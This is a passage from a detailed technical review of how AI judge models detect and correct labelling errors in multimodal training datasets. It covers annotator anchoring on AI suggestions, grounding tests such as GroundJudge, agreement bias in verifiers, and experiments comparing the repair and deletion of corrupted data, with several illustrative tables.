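Penquitt and colleagues collected such distributions for four datasets of bounding boxes, asking at least 11 people about each object and another 11 about ambiguous ones. They also asked experts to assess a sample. Across the datasets, the average vote share was 0.74 to 0.84 for labels the experts considered clearly right, 0.39 to 0.45 for doubtful labels and 0.17 to 0.29 for wrong ones. The votes therefore agreed with the experts' assessments on average, though individual objects varied widely. Collecting 11 answers per object would be too expensive for most large datasets, but a developer could do so for contested cases only.

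The level of agreement required also affects how many errors a dataset seems to contain. On COCO, Penquitt and colleagues counted 16,219 missing boxes when half the annotators had to agree on an object. The count fell to 2,685 when they required 80% agreement and a height of at least 40 pixels. Most of the difference may come from small objects, but it shows that a system that adds every missing box is also applying a rule about which objects should have one.

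An unclear rule should be corrected in the instructions. One decision about toy guns can then apply to every toy gun in the dataset, while a judge that decides image by image may treat them inconsistently. But a bad decision also applies throughout the dataset. Volkov and colleagues acknowledge that a wrong entry in their shared table of definitions affects every image that contains that class.

Often the best response to a disagreement is to leave the label unchanged. If competent people can defend the stored label, replacing it with another defensible one gains nothing and risks damaging the data. The prompt should therefore have the judge decide whether the stored label is acceptable, not whether it is the best one. Ambiguous cases can still go to a person when the judge's confidence is low, but low confidence doesn't show which kind of disagreement that person has to settle.

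### How a suggestion sways the person checking it

A person who sees the model's answer first may no longer judge independently. Schroeder, Roy and Kabbara (2025), in *Just Put a Human in the Loop?*, measured this effect with 410 annotators, who assigned themes to excerpts from community conversations. Five people labelled each excerpt. Without suggestions, a majority of the five chose 40% of the labels that GPT-4 had assigned. When other annotators saw GPT-4's labels as suggestions, a majority chose between 81% and 87% of them.

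The suggestions also made the model look better. GPT-4's F1 score was 0.47 against the unassisted labels and 0.79 against the labels from people who had seen its suggestions, although its answers were the same. The theme "basing decisions on data" went from 4 excerpts to 19. The annotators felt more confident with suggestions but did not work faster.

Annotators also agree with each other more, because they all see the same suggestion. The share of GPT-4's labels that all five annotators chose rose from 8% to as much as 38%. A kappa calculated from such labels would overstate both how well people agree on the task and how well the model agrees with them.

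The conversations left room for interpretation, but people also accept wrong suggestions when there is a clear right answer. In *Bias in the Loop* (Beck, Eckman and colleagues, 2025), 2,784 people checked greenhouse gas figures from company reports. The instructions presented each figure as an AI's answer, but the researchers had chosen the figures and planted the errors. Participants caught 82% of errors such as swapped digits, but only 31% of those they could detect only by understanding the task's rules.

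Beck and colleagues required some participants to enter the right value whenever they rejected a figure. These participants rejected fewer figures, so they missed more errors but raised fewer false alarms, and their overall accuracy was no lower. In an audit, it would be better for reviewers to mark errors first and write corrections later, so that the extra work doesn't discourage them from reporting problems. Participants who were sceptical of AI caught more errors than those who liked it, but they also rejected more correct figures. A bonus for accuracy made no clear difference.

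Suggestions from people can have a similar effect. Penquitt and colleagues normally showed annotators a class proposed by an earlier annotator for each box, but left it out for a small sample. For kitchen objects in COCO, the proposed class's share of the vote was 16.8 percentage points higher when annotators could see the proposal. On KITTI, showing the proposed class did not increase its share. A statistical correction reduced the bias for kitchen objects to 7.2 points.

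Agreement figures from people who review a model's verdicts should be read with the same caution. In the 2024 study by Chen and colleagues, reviewers agreed with 79% of GPT-4V's verdicts on pairs of answers, but on the same ten collections the verdicts matched people's independent choices only 68% of the time. The reviewers may have been swayed by the verdicts, or accepted reasonable ones that they would not have chosen themselves.

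In the experiment by Schroeder and colleagues, annotators followed suggestions about as often whether or not they knew that an AI had made them, so hiding the source is not enough to keep suggestions from swaying people. The Prague group's case study used a stronger safeguard by showing annotators several competing answers. But it had no comparison group that reviewed the items again without GPT-4o's answer, so annotators may have adopted some labels because they were persuasive rather than right. The safest procedure is to have people answer first, then show them the model's answer and record any change.

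### Who should decide

Volkov and colleagues argue that multimodal models now match or beat untrained crowd workers at labelling. If so, a model could label everything first, and people could concentrate on doubtful cases. The replacement tests support the claim for some tasks. In many of the combinations that passed, replacing a person's label with the model's even increased agreement. The disputed photographs also support it, because GPT-4o found mistakes and omissions by people with much more training than a typical crowd worker. GPT-4o dates from 2024, and newer models will probably find more.

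The new ImageNet labels give a comparison less favourable to models. Among the 48,114 images with at least one valid class, the original crowd labels were valid for 91% and GPT-5.4's answers for 78%. The comparison puts GPT-5.4 at a disadvantage, because it had to name the object without a list, and a program then matched its answer to the nearest class, while the crowd workers only had to confirm or reject a proposed class. A fair test would have both people and models check proposed labels, which is also closer to what a judge of training data does.

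The argument for leaving contested cases to trained people is strongest when the rule is unclear. Whether a toy gun belongs in a class of guns, for example, depends on what the dataset is for, so seeing the image more accurately can't settle it. A model can propose a rule, but someone who knows the dataset's purpose has to accept it. Models also failed more than half of the replacement tests, even with their best prompts. But trained people make mistakes too. The Prague annotators were not wildlife experts, they all came from Europe, and they abandoned many of their own corrections on a second look.

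The evidence favours dividing the work by the cause of the disagreement. A model is well suited to searching a whole dataset for plain errors and overlooked objects, and people can check a sample of its corrections. When competent people still disagree after seeing the same evidence, a trained team should decide whether to write a new rule or accept several answers. The model can then apply that decision to all affected images. To test a new rule, the team can have several people use it to label a fresh sample without seeing the model's answers, then check whether their kappa has risen.

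## How a judge can be wrong while sounding right

A judge model can find plain errors in a dataset only if its verdicts depend on the image. Its written reasons don't prove this, because it can write "the photograph shows a red umbrella" whatever the photograph shows. Researchers therefore change the judge's inputs and check whether its verdicts change too.

### Judging from the text alone

The simplest way to test whether a judge relies on the image is to remove it. Zou, Sridhar and colleagues (2026), in *When Vision-Language Models Judge Without Seeing*, had six models pick the better of two answers to a question about an image. On one dataset, GPT-4o matched people's choices 66.5% of the time with the image and 65.5% without it. Across all six models and two datasets, including the image never raised agreement with people by more than about four percentage points.

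One reason is that people usually preferred the more informative answer, which a judge can often identify from the text. When the more informative answer was the worse one, GPT-4o was 59 points less accurate and Gemini 2.5 Flash 41 points less. In one example, the judge compared two answers to a question about the name of a park. One correctly said that the name wasn't visible, and the other invented a name and said it was written on a bench. The judge chose the invented name, although the same model answered correctly when asked the question directly. Length explains only part of this preference, since GPT-4o's gap was still 45 points when the answers were equally long.

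A judge that checks one caption at a time doesn't choose between answers, but the bias could matter when a system chooses between an original and several rewrites, as VERITAS does. It might choose a rewrite with an invented detail over a plain, accurate caption. Zou and colleagues have the judge first correct both answers against the image and then compare each with its corrected version, which improved performance by up to 9.8%.

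Khanbayov and Kurban (2026), in *A Low Grounding Score Is Not an Ungrounded Judge*, present a more direct test called GroundJudge, which keeps the text fixed and changes only the image. It starts with a correct worked answer and inserts one false visual claim. Suppose a bar in a chart stands at 40 and the altered answer puts it at 60. The judge scores the altered answer with four images:

- the true chart, re-encoded without changing its content
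- a blank image
- a mismatched image from elsewhere
- an edited chart in which the bar really does stand at 60

A judge that uses the chart should reject the answer with the true image and accept it with the edited one. The test measures how often this happens:

grounding score = share of verdicts that change with the edited image − share that change with the re-encoded image

The subtraction removes changes unrelated to the content. A judge that ignores the image scores 0 and a perfect one scores 1. The average scores of the nine judges in the study over four datasets ranged from −0.01 for Llama-3.2-Vision to 0.70 for Gemini 3.5 Flash, the newest of them.

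It would be easy to conclude that Llama ignores images, but Khanbayov and Kurban warn against this. A verdict can follow an edit only if the edit changes what the judge reads from the picture. If the change is hard to perceive, or the model's expectations outweigh it, a judge that does look will also score low. They therefore add a test on the unedited image, which counts how often the judge scores the correct answer above the altered one. A judge that ignores the image should manage this no more than half the time. Under the paper's assumptions, the results also show how often the judge could read a detail in the original but not after the edit:

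missed edits = detection rate − grounding score − share of verdicts that change with the re-encoded image

For Gemini 3.5 Flash, this is 0.87 − 0.70 − 0.03 = 0.14.

In six of the 36 combinations of judge and dataset, the grounding score was below 0.2 but the detection rate was above one half. In the clearest case, Llama detected the false claim in all 22 science questions but had a grounding score of 0. Khanbayov and Kurban call these cases certified false alarms, which is too strong for some of them because the detection rates have no margins of error. The edits in the Llama case may not have been hard to see. A follow-up experiment showed that, on the science questions, the cutoff that turns a score into a verdict can hide changes in the score. In another experiment, larger edits did not reliably change more verdicts for three of four judges. A low grounding score is therefore poor evidence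 that a judge ignores the image, but the reason for it is often unknown.

Verdict changes with a blank image are even harder to interpret, because the four commercial judges may have been reacting more to the absence of a picture than to the picture's content. They changed their verdicts 77% of the time when the image was blank and 57% of the time when it was the wrong image.

A developer can run the detection test on captions that people have already checked by changing one visual detail in each and counting how often the judge prefers the true version. This can identify a judge that ignores the image, but it doesn't replace measuring precision and recall. When judges had to choose among candidate answers about a chart, they picked one that contradicted the chart 11% to 71% of the time, depending on the judge, and neither GroundJudge score reliably predicted which judges did this most often.

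### Approving too readily

Some judges use the image but still approve work they should reject. *Let's Think in Two Steps* (Andrade, Cha and colleagues, 2025) calls this agreement bias and studies it in models that check whether a software agent has completed a task, such as adding the cheapest opaque phone case to a shopping cart. The judge receives the task, the agent's actions and a screenshot of each step. The table shows results for about 1,300 attempts, with and without a remedy called self-grounded verification.

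| Judge | Failures caught | Failures caught with remedy | Successes accepted | Successes accepted with remedy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 mini | 40% | 65% | 96% | 92% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 55% | 76% | 94% | 88% |
| GPT-4.1 | 64% | 78% | 90% | 87% |
| GPT-5 | 78% | 87% | 86% | 85% |

Judges often wrote reasoning that justified a failed attempt. Taking the majority of several verdicts hardly helped, because when a judge is usually wrong about an attempt, the majority verdict will usually be wrong too. The verdicts available to the judge mattered more. On one set of web tasks, a judge caught 47% of failures when it could answer "partial success" but only 36% when it had to choose between success and failure. A caption judge limited to "correct" and "incorrect" might also catch more errors with a third option.

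In self-grounded verification, the model first sees only the task and the opening screenshot, and describes what a successful attempt should involve. It then judges the attempt with that description in its prompt. Because the model writes the description before seeing the attempt, the attempt can't influence the standard it is judged by. This method raised the failure detection rate by up to 25 percentage points.

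Andrade and colleagues did not test captions or labels. An equivalent remedy there would have the judge describe the image before it receives the caption, much as Qi and Wang hide the stored label. The stricter judge also rejects more good work, which matters when errors are rare. Suppose 500 of 10,000 captions are wrong and the rates in the table apply to them. With the remedy, Gemini 2.5 Flash would find 380 errors instead of 275, but its false flags would rise from 570 to 1,140 and its precision would fall from 0.33 to 0.25. GPT-5 would find 435 errors instead of 390, and its precision would stay at about 0.23. Some of the extra rejections in the study may have been justified, since the benchmark counted an agent as successful even if it bought the first product in the list and that product happened to be the cheapest.

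Plausible explanations can also mislead multimodal judges into accepting wrong answers, as Cai, Wang and colleagues found in *A Plausible Explanation Is Enough to Mislead Multimodal Judges* (2026). A model that re-checks a rewrite should therefore not see the corrector's reasons. In Betala and colleagues' system, for example, the image-based corrector writes a short explanation of each change. A re-checker that reads "the image shows an empty container" may accept the new caption even if the container is full. The re-checker needs only the image, the old and new text, and any rules for the dataset.

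### Lacking the context

A judge can't detect a conflict with something it never received. *The Anatomy of a Blind Spot* (Kumar, Pothuneedi and Bandak, 2026) tested this with text-only judges. In one example, an assistant had retrieved three passages about building costs and answered that they did not give the price of adding a second floor. A judge with only the answer found nothing wrong in three attempts. When it also had the passages, it pointed out that one of them gave a price per square foot.

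Three judges checked 1,100 claims, with and without the source document. Each judge's score was the average of the share of unsupported claims it flagged and the share of supported claims it left alone, so chance would give 0.50. The judges scored 0.57 to 0.59 without the document and 0.78 to 0.80 with it. The most expensive judge cost at least ten times as much as the cheapest, but it scored lower without the document than the cheapest did with it.

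For image data, the judge needs the picture and anything else that determines whether the annotation is right, such as the question, the English caption or the labelling rules (for example, whether a toy gun counts as a gun).

Extra context can also make a judge flag correct text as wrong. When Kumar and colleagues gave a judge a news article, it wrongly flagged 31% of the correct sentences in summaries of that article. Adding a correct human-written summary raised this to 70%. They suggest that the judge treated any fact missing from the human summary as unsupported, even if the article contained it. But on questions with a single right answer, adding that answer improved the judge's accuracy. By analogy, a trusted label could help a judge check labels chosen from a fixed list of classes, but a reference caption could make it reject other correct captions of the same picture.

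When the judge saw only the three source sentences closest to each claim, 11% of the text on average, it kept 98% of its recall, although false flags rose slightly. Numbering the source's sentences and requiring the judge to cite one for each error reduced false flags from 3.4 to 2.9 per error-free answer. A judge of captions could similarly be required to mark the part of the image that contradicts the text, but the study had no images, so this is untested.

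The most worrying result comes from a system that acted on an uninformed judge's reports. Kumar and colleagues gave a judge 1,080 answers that had to meet requirements such as a word limit, but did not show it the requirements. The models that had written the answers then revised them using the judge's reports, and a program checked the results.

| Stage | Requirements met |
|---|---|
| Before revision | 84% |
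| After reports from a judge without the requirements | 70% |
| After an instruction to revise, with no report | 87% |
| After reports from a judge with the requirements | 88% |
| After a perfect list of failures | 90% |

The uninformed judge's reports led to 90 repairs and 331 new failures. In 185 of those failures, the judge had flagged a requirement that the answer already met. The other 146 were requirements the judge had not mentioned, which the models broke while editing something else. This is another reason to keep rewrites small. On a sample of 300 answers, repeating the process lowered the share of requirements met from 85% to 68% over three rounds.

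Hiding all the requirements is an extreme test, but acting on the judge's reports still lowered performance by 8 percentage points when the judge saw the user's request without its rules on format and wording. Giving the judge the requirements doesn't guarantee improvement either, since Gemini 2.5 Flash had them and did barely better than a plain instruction to revise.

### Missing a faulty step behind a correct answer

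Some training examples include step-by-step reasoning as well as a final answer. Suppose a question asks which of two bars in a chart is taller, and the reasoning gives their heights as 40 and 30 when they are 55 and 30. The final answer is still right, so the example would pass a check against a known answer, but it would train a model to misread the chart.

Chen, Yao and colleagues (2026), in *Advancing Multimodal Judge Models through a Capability-Oriented Benchmark and MCTS-Driven Data Generation*, test this with a benchmark called M-JudgeBench. They chose fairly easy questions that several models answered correctly, then had a model insert one error into the reasoning without changing the final answer. The error was a misreading of the image, a faulty inference or a small slip such as a wrong unit. The judge then chose between the original and altered versions, so guessing would score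 50%. The last column comes from a separate test, where the judge chose between a correct answer without reasoning and a wrong answer with reasoning.

| Judge | Misread image | Faulty inference | Small slip | Correct answer without reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 99% | 97% | 92% | 23% |
| GPT-5, thinking mode | 97% | 97% | 82% | 21% |
| GPT-4o | 90% | 97% | 70% | 4% |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 90% | 95% | 77% | 3% |
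| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 55% | 58% | 41% | 4% |

Strong models caught nearly all the visual and logical errors, while Qwen2.5-VL-7B performed close to chance. The strong models' results probably overstate how well they would check training data, because they were comparing two nearly identical texts, which draws attention to the difference. A judge checking training data usually has only one worked answer and no error-free version to compare it with.

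In the last column, every judge chose the reasoned but wrong answer far more often than the correct one. The judges may not have known the right answers, since none of the models used to write the answers had produced correct reasoning for these questions. Not knowing would only bring scores down to about 50%, though, so scores of 3% or 4% show a strong preference for answers that come with reasoning. A judge with this preference might reject a short, correct label in favour of a well-argued but wrong one.

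Chen and colleagues also trained judges on pairs of correct and incorrect reasoning of different lengths. For Qwen3-VL-8B, accuracy on length-bias tests rose from 25% to 45%. Accuracy on faulty steps rose from 84% to 92%, but training on existing preference data alone achieved the same. The new data therefore seems to have helped with the preference for long answers but not with finding faulty steps.

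### How well models see now

Newer models make fewer mistakes than most of the judges in these tests. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 models on 544 questions that people find easy, such as how many coffee mugs in a picture have no steam rising from them. The five best models answered 96% to 98% correctly on a single try, but averaged 86% when they had to be right every time across repeated tries and closely related versions of a question. Errors in visual perception accounted for 73% of the wrong answers across the models tested, and extra reasoning helped much less with visual perception than with text.

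The researchers kept only questions that had caused at least one error in a group of earlier models, so the failure rates would be lower on a random set of easy questions. Still, *HumanSightBench* (2026) also reports consistent weaknesses on 2,876 visual questions that people find easy. The poor recall on misplaced boxes may be a similar problem, since spotting them requires seeing exactly where an object ends.

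Even if a judge classifies 97% of correct examples and 97% of wrong examples accurately, most of its flags will be false when only 2% of the examples are wrong. If its verdict changes when it receives the same image again or a slightly different question, the system can treat the change as a warning and send the example to a person. This check misses mistakes that the judge makes every time.

### What these failures do to a dataset

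A judge that relies on what is typical will make more mistakes on unusual examples. Suppose a photograph shows a yellow fire engine and the caption correctly calls it yellow. A judge biased toward red fire engines may flag the caption, and a corrector with the same bias may change "yellow" to "red". The dataset then loses one of its few examples of a yellow fire engine and gains an error.

A low overall damage rate can hide a high rate among unusual captions. In a hypothetical set of 10,000 correct captions, 200 describe something unusual. The judge wrongly flags 2% of the ordinary captions and 30% of the unusual ones, and the corrector spoils half of those it receives. It therefore spoils 98 ordinary captions (1%) and 30 unusual ones (15%), but the overall rate is only 1.3%. A random audit of 200 captions would include about four unusual ones, so a developer who cares about rare cases should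 sample them separately.

The evidence for this effect is mostly indirect. Vasa and colleagues say that the valid boxes their system removed often showed rare or ambiguous objects, but they did not compare removal rates for rare and common ones. *The Homogenization Problem in LLMs* (2026) notes that generative models generally fail to capture the full diversity of their training data. *Is Convergence Inevitable?* (2026) cites studies in which models trained repeatedly on model-written data gradually lost the rare parts of the original distribution. A correction system keeps the images and usually most of the original text, so it should lose less. It is reasonable to infer that it pushes rare examples towards common ones, but none of these studies measured how often this happens.

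The evidence on wording is more direct. *Synthetic Eggs in Many Baskets* (2025) compared language models trained on text from one model with others trained on text from several. Models trained on a single source were worse at predicting text written by people, and using several sources helped preserve a varied vocabulary. This suggests that one corrector model could make captions more uniform than several would, although the study did not involve correcting captions.

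Rewriting can also increase variety. *Xray-Visual Models* (2026) found repetitive phrasing in about 3% of its model-written video captions and removed it by having a second language model rewrite the captions more vividly. Another option is to store several captions for each image, which *i1* (2026) found better than one for training an image generator. A correction system could keep an accurate original beside its rewrite. Comparing the vocabulary before and after correction would show whether the wording had narrowed.

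Mistakes are hardest to notice when the judge and the corrector both make them. Suppose a corrector writes 1,000 captions, 850 right and 150 wrong, and the judge re-checks them, approving 90% of the right ones. If the judge's mistakes are mostly unrelated to the corrector's, it might approve 30% of the wrong captions, but if it misreads the images exactly as the corrector did, it approves all of them.

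| | Mostly separate mistakes | Same mistakes |
|---|---|---|
| Right captions approved | 765 | 765 |
| Wrong captions approved | 45 | 150 |
| Approval rate | 81% | 92% |

In this example, which uses invented numbers, the approval rate rises although the data are worse. Researchers have measured shared errors among models that vote. Kumar and colleagues avoided using a judge to score their revisions because correlated errors would have looked like improvement. A human audit should therefore include captions that every model approved.

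## What correction does to the model trained on the data

Correcting training data is worthwhile only if it produces a better model than leaving the data alone or deleting the suspect examples. The results so far are mixed. Correcting captions changed Betala and colleagues' BLEU scores by between −0.1 and +1.3 points. Deletion alone achieved nearly all of the VERITAS system's gain on reading text. In Alqahtani and colleagues' work, the model trained on the data with the most repairs had the worst Object HalBench score of any trained model. None of these teams knew which of their examples were wrong, so they couldn't tell how much even perfect correction would have helped. Researchers who deliberately corrupt clean data can measure this, because they still have the right answers.

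### How much harm wrong answers do

In *Corrupted but Not Broken*, Gou, Yang and colleagues (2025) studied visual instruction tuning, the training stage in which a multimodal model learns to answer questions about images. They took 100,000 examples from LLaVA-1.5's training data and had GPT-4o replace some of the answers with wrong ones. They prompted it for answers that would look plausible without the image and that only the image could disprove. In one answer, GPT-4o changed a lobster sandwich and clam chowder to a turkey sandwich and tomato soup. In others, it changed the writing on a wall from "British tennis" to "French tennis" or moved a bounding box.

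They then trained models on the data and averaged their scores on 11 benchmarks after converting each score to a 0–100 scale. The table shows results for Qwen2-VL-2B, a small multimodal model. MMBench has multiple-choice questions, and LLaVA-Wild has open-ended ones.

| Wrong answers in the training data | Average of 11 benchmarks | POPE | MMBench | LLaVA-Wild |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 64.7 | 86.2 | 59.9 | 66.6 |
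| 10% | 64.6 | 86.5 | 56.9 | 68.2 |
| 20% | 62.9 | 84.7 | 51.9 | 69.7 |
| 30% | 60.1 | 83.9 | 48.0 | 63.5 |
| 40% | 58.6 | 74.9 | 42.3 | 67.7 |
| 50% | 51.1 | 53.8 | 24.7 | 66.0 |

Raising the share of wrong answers from zero to 10% lowered the average score by only 0.1 points, while raising it from 40% to 50% lowered it by 7.5. If 10% of this dataset had been wrong, correcting every error would therefore have made almost no difference to the average. The effect varied widely between benchmarks, though. MMBench fell 3 points when the first 10% of answers were made wrong, and LLaVA-Wild hardly changed even when half were wrong. Each score appears to come from a single training run, so changes of a point or two may be chance.

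The harm was also mostly limited to the types of question that had wrong answers. Gou and colleagues trained a larger model on data that was 60% corrupted but in which all the short-answer questions were correct. Its scores on short-answer benchmarks stayed close to those of a model trained on clean data, and the same was true of multiple-choice questions and conversations when those were spared instead. The three types differ mainly in the form of the answer, not in what the model has to see, so the model apparently learned to answer wrongly in certain formats more than it learned false things about images. A developer who corrects captions should therefore look for an improvement in captioning first.

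### How much repair can add to deletion

The next table shows scores for a LLaVA-1.5 model built on the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1.

| Training data | Average of 11 benchmarks |
|---|---|
| 100,000 right answers | 61.7 |
| 40,000 right and 60,000 wrong answers | 39.1 |
| Only the 40,000 right answers | 59.3 |
| 40,000 right and 60,000 wrong answers, with 1.4% of the model's weights disabled afterwards | 57.1 |

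The wrong answers lowered the score by 22.6 points. Deleting them all would recover 20.2 of those points, and replacing them all with right answers would recover all 22.6. So in this experiment, repair could add at most 2.4 points over deletion, even with a perfect judge and corrector. Some of those 2.4 points may come from longer training, because the smaller dataset left after deletion probably gave the model fewer training steps.

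This is a strong result for deletion, but the conditions were favourable. The wrong answers were spread at random, so the 40,000 remaining examples covered the same subjects as the full set. Natural errors tend to cluster, as they did among the "letters" in Larson and Leach's document collection, so deleting them would shrink some categories much more than others. A real judge also deletes good examples, and losing them matters more when the dataset is small.

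The last row shows that the damage was largely reversible. Gou and colleagues scored each weight by multiplying it by the gradient of the loss, which estimates how much the loss would change if the weight were zero. They then zeroed the weights that mattered most for producing wrong answers, except those that also mattered for right answers. This raised the score from 39.1 to 57.1 without further training, so the model must have kept most of its ability to answer correctly. They also restored most of a damaged model's performance by training it further on 20,000 right answers. A developer who discovers errors after training may therefore not have to start again.

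### Using the damaged model to find clean examples

Further training requires clean examples, and Gou and colleagues used the damaged model itself to find them. A common method is to keep the examples with the lowest loss, meaning those whose recorded answers the model assigns the highest probability. This works poorly after training on wrong answers, because the training has made those answers more probable too. In the method they call self-validation, they instead showed the model the image, the question and the recorded answer, and asked whether the answer was correct. The corrupted training had not included this format, so the wrong answers had less effect on the model's judgments.

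They tested both methods on data in which half the answers were wrong. With the cutoff set to keep half of the right answers, 61% of the examples that Qwen2-VL-2B kept by loss were right, compared with 87% of those it kept by self-validation. Surprisingly, a model trained only on clean data did slightly worse at self-validation, with 81%.

They explain this with Bayes' rule. If *c* is the share of wrong answers in the data, then for a given image and question

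P(answer is right) = 1 − *c* × P(this answer, if the answer is wrong) / P(this answer)

Training on some wrong answers teaches the model what wrong answers look like. For wrong answers, the probability in the fraction's numerator then rises faster than the one in its denominator, so the model becomes more likely to reject them. Most of this effect appeared when only 10% of answers were corrupted.

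The model may have learned only to recognise how GPT-4o writes wrong answers, which would not help with natural errors. One experiment partly addresses this. A weak model trained on 20,000 correct examples answered the questions in the dataset, and its answers were mixed half and half with the originals. A 7-billion-parameter model trained on the mixture scored 47.8, compared with 59.8 on clean data. Further training on the examples it selected by self-validation raised its score to 57.2. The weak model also has its own writing style, so this is only moderate evidence that the method would work on errors made by people.

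Self-validation is better at finding a small clean set than at finding errors. Suppose 50,000 of 100,000 answers are wrong. If the model keeps half of the correct answers, and 87% of the answers it keeps are correct, it keeps about 28,700 and rejects about 71,300. Only 65% of the rejected answers are wrong, so rewriting them all would put 25,000 correct answers at risk.

Further training on a small clean set can repair much of the damage from flawed data. The Llama-based model scored 49.1 after training on data with half the answers wrong. Further training on the 30,000 examples it rated most likely to be right raised its score to 60.2. Models with 3 and 7 billion parameters recovered almost completely, but one with 0.5 billion rose only from 36.0 to 42.3, compared with 45.8 on clean data. Training a fresh model on the selected examples worked less well than continuing with the damaged one.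 Perhaps the damaged model had still learned something useful from the flawed data, but it had also trained for much longer in total.

The experiment with the weak model also shows the harm a bad corrector could do, since it amounts to having an inadequate model rewrite half of a clean dataset. The LLaVA-Wild score fell from 65.0 to 33.4, while replacing the same share of answers with deliberately wrong ones from GPT-4o lowered it only to 55.2. GPT-4o had usually changed a few words in a well-written answer, whereas the weak model wrote the whole answer itself. Style may explain much of the difference, so a test of correction has to separate the effects of style and accuracy.

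### Flipping disputed labels

Gou and colleagues did not rewrite any wrong answers. *Are LLMs Better than Reported?* (Nahum, Calderon and colleagues, 2024), an earlier study of text without images, compared automatic relabelling with deletion. The task in its four datasets is to judge whether a short text is consistent with a source passage. In one example, the passage describes Hillary Clinton as the Democratic Party's nominee in 2016, the text is "She is the nominee in 2016", and the original label is "inconsistent".

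GPT-4 and Google's PaLM 2 each answered every question with four prompts, and the researchers averaged the probabilities. If the average favoured the opposite label to the dataset's, two of the researchers checked the example without seeing either label, then discussed any disagreements. They did this for 160 examples from each dataset. The last column below is calculated from the other two.

| Dataset | Labels the models disputed | Labels found to be wrong | Disputes in which the models were right |
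|---|---|---|---|
| MNBM (summaries) | 39.4% | 16.9% | 43% |
| BEGIN (dialogue) | 34.4% | 21.2% | 62% |
| VitaminC (fact checking) | 17.5% | 8.1% | 46% |
| PAWS (paraphrases) | 22.5% | 6.2% | 28% |

Nobody rechecked the labels that the models accepted, so the true error rates may be higher than 6% to 21%. But some of the errors may be ambiguous cases, since the two researchers' agreement had a kappa of only 0.49 before their discussion and 0.85 after it.

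The models were right in about 46% of the disputes, and more often when they were more confident. More than two thirds of the labels they disputed with over 95% confidence were wrong, compared with fewer than half at some lower confidence levels. The models were therefore overconfident. Newer models would probably do better.

The researchers then used the disputes to clean separate training data, either flipping the disputed labels or deleting the examples. With only two possible labels, each flip either corrects an error or adds one, so flipping reduces errors only when precision is above 50%. At a precision of two thirds, for example, flipping 300 labels corrects 200 errors and adds 100. Flipping every disputed label would probably have added more errors than it corrected.

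This matches what happened when Nahum and colleagues trained DeBERTa, a small text classifier, on the corrected data. The classifier improved as they raised the confidence required for a change, with gains of up to 4% over the original data, averaged over five runs. At high confidence, flipping labels worked better than deleting examples. They suggest this is because flipping keeps the dataset the same size, which is plausible given that it had at most 3,360 examples to begin with. Flipping or deleting the same number at random didn't help, so the gain must have come from the models' choice of labels.

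The test labels slightly favour the method because the researchers rechecked only the labels that the same two models disputed. Any mistake the models shared with the original annotators stayed in the test set.

Correcting the test set also had a large effect. The researchers compared nine models using ROC AUC, the probability that a model gives a randomly chosen consistent text a higher score than an inconsistent one. GPT-4 rose from 0.81 on the original labels to 0.93 on the corrected ones and moved from third place to first. DeBERTa, trained on the original labels, fell from 0.84 to 0.80 and dropped from second place to eighth. It had apparently learned some of the dataset's mistakes, which raised its score when the test labels contained the same mistakes. Correcting training data can therefore look useless, or even harmful, if the test set has the same errors.

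### When the trained model's score guides the repairs

In *AutoDataBench*, Yuan, Li and colleagues (2026) gave recent language models a corrupted dataset to clean and scored each one by how well a small model performed after training on the cleaned version. The data, again without images, teach a model to use software tools. Each example contains a user's request, a list of available functions and the correct function call.

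A program had corrupted 42% of the 40,001 examples in seven ways. For instance, it deleted an input from a call, chose the wrong function, or replaced the request with another one for the same function. A format check can catch some of these errors, but finding a mismatched request requires understanding it. The seven models had to discover the problems themselves. They could not read the examples one by one, so they wrote code and used a smaller model for bulk work. In each round, they submitted up to 16,000 examples, a fixed procedure trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model on them, and the seven models received the trained model's score on 2,000 test questions. A second test stayed hidden throughout.

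| Training data | Test used for feedback | Hidden test |
|---|---|---|
| Random examples from the corrupted data | 70.5 | 55.2 |
| Examples from the data before corruption | 81.7 | 60.2 |
| Data prepared by the seven models (range of averages) | 80.8 to 82.0 | 57.3 to 59.4 |

Every model closed at least 93% of the gap between corrupted and clean data on the test used for feedback, but only 41% to 84% on the hidden test. Each run usually made about ten attempts and kept the one with the best feedback score, so part of the improvement was probably specific to the feedback test.

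The first dataset submitted in each run scored 73.2 on average, less than 3 points above the random sample. Some of these datasets may have been left uncleaned on purpose, as a baseline. Still, most of the gain came after the models had seen how their data performed. A system that corrects a dataset only once, and doesn't train on the result and try again, may achieve much less.

These results don't show that repair is better than deletion. The program had left 23,124 examples untouched, so a perfect filter could have filled the 16,000 places without repairing anything. The models could also change the mix of examples or write new ones. Some made careful repairs. GLM-5.2, for example, converted numbers stored as text back into numbers but left non-numeric IDs alone. Yuan and colleagues acknowledge that they did not isolate the effect of individual changes.

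### Comparing five versions of the same data

To isolate the effect of correction, a developer can train the same model on five versions of a dataset. The scores below are invented.

| Version | Score | What a comparison with the rewritten version shows |
|---|---|---|
| Original data | 60.0 | Whether the system helps at all |
| Flagged examples deleted | 60.8 | Whether rewriting is better than deleting |
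| Flagged examples rewritten | 62.0 | – |
| Same number of random examples rewritten | 61.5 | Whether it matters which examples the judge flags |
| Flagged examples corrected by people | 62.4 | How much a better corrector could add |

Here the system gains 2.0 points by rewriting the flagged examples, whereas deleting them would gain only 0.8. Rewriting random examples gains 1.5 points, so the judge's choice of examples adds only 0.5. Most of the gain comes from adding the corrector's text to the data. The corrector may write better captions than the original annotators, or its style may be easier for the trained model to imitate. Imitation is a particular concern when the corrector and the trained model are related, as they were in Betala and colleagues' system.

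A random sample also contains some real errors, which the corrector may fix. To separate the effect of style from that of accuracy, people can check the random examples and keep only those that were right both before and after rewriting. If training on these rewrites still raises the score, the gain can't come from correcting errors. The random and flagged examples should match in language and length, and the same tool should rewrite both. The corrector's prompt should match too, but only flagged captions come with a description of their error. The simplest solution is to leave the description out for both groups, although this may make the corrector slightly worse.

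The people who correct the flagged examples should not see the corrector's version first, because it could sway them. If training on their corrections doesn't raise the score either, the errors may do little harm, as with the first 10% in Gou and colleagues' experiment, or the test may not be sensitive enough. If training on the corrector's version gives a higher score than training on theirs, the corrector's version may be more accurate, but the developer should also check whether the test rewards its style.

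All five models should train for the same number of steps. With 10,000 examples and 100 examples per step, three passes through the data take 300 steps. Deleting 1,400 examples would reduce the total to 258, so the model trained on the smaller dataset should continue to step 300.

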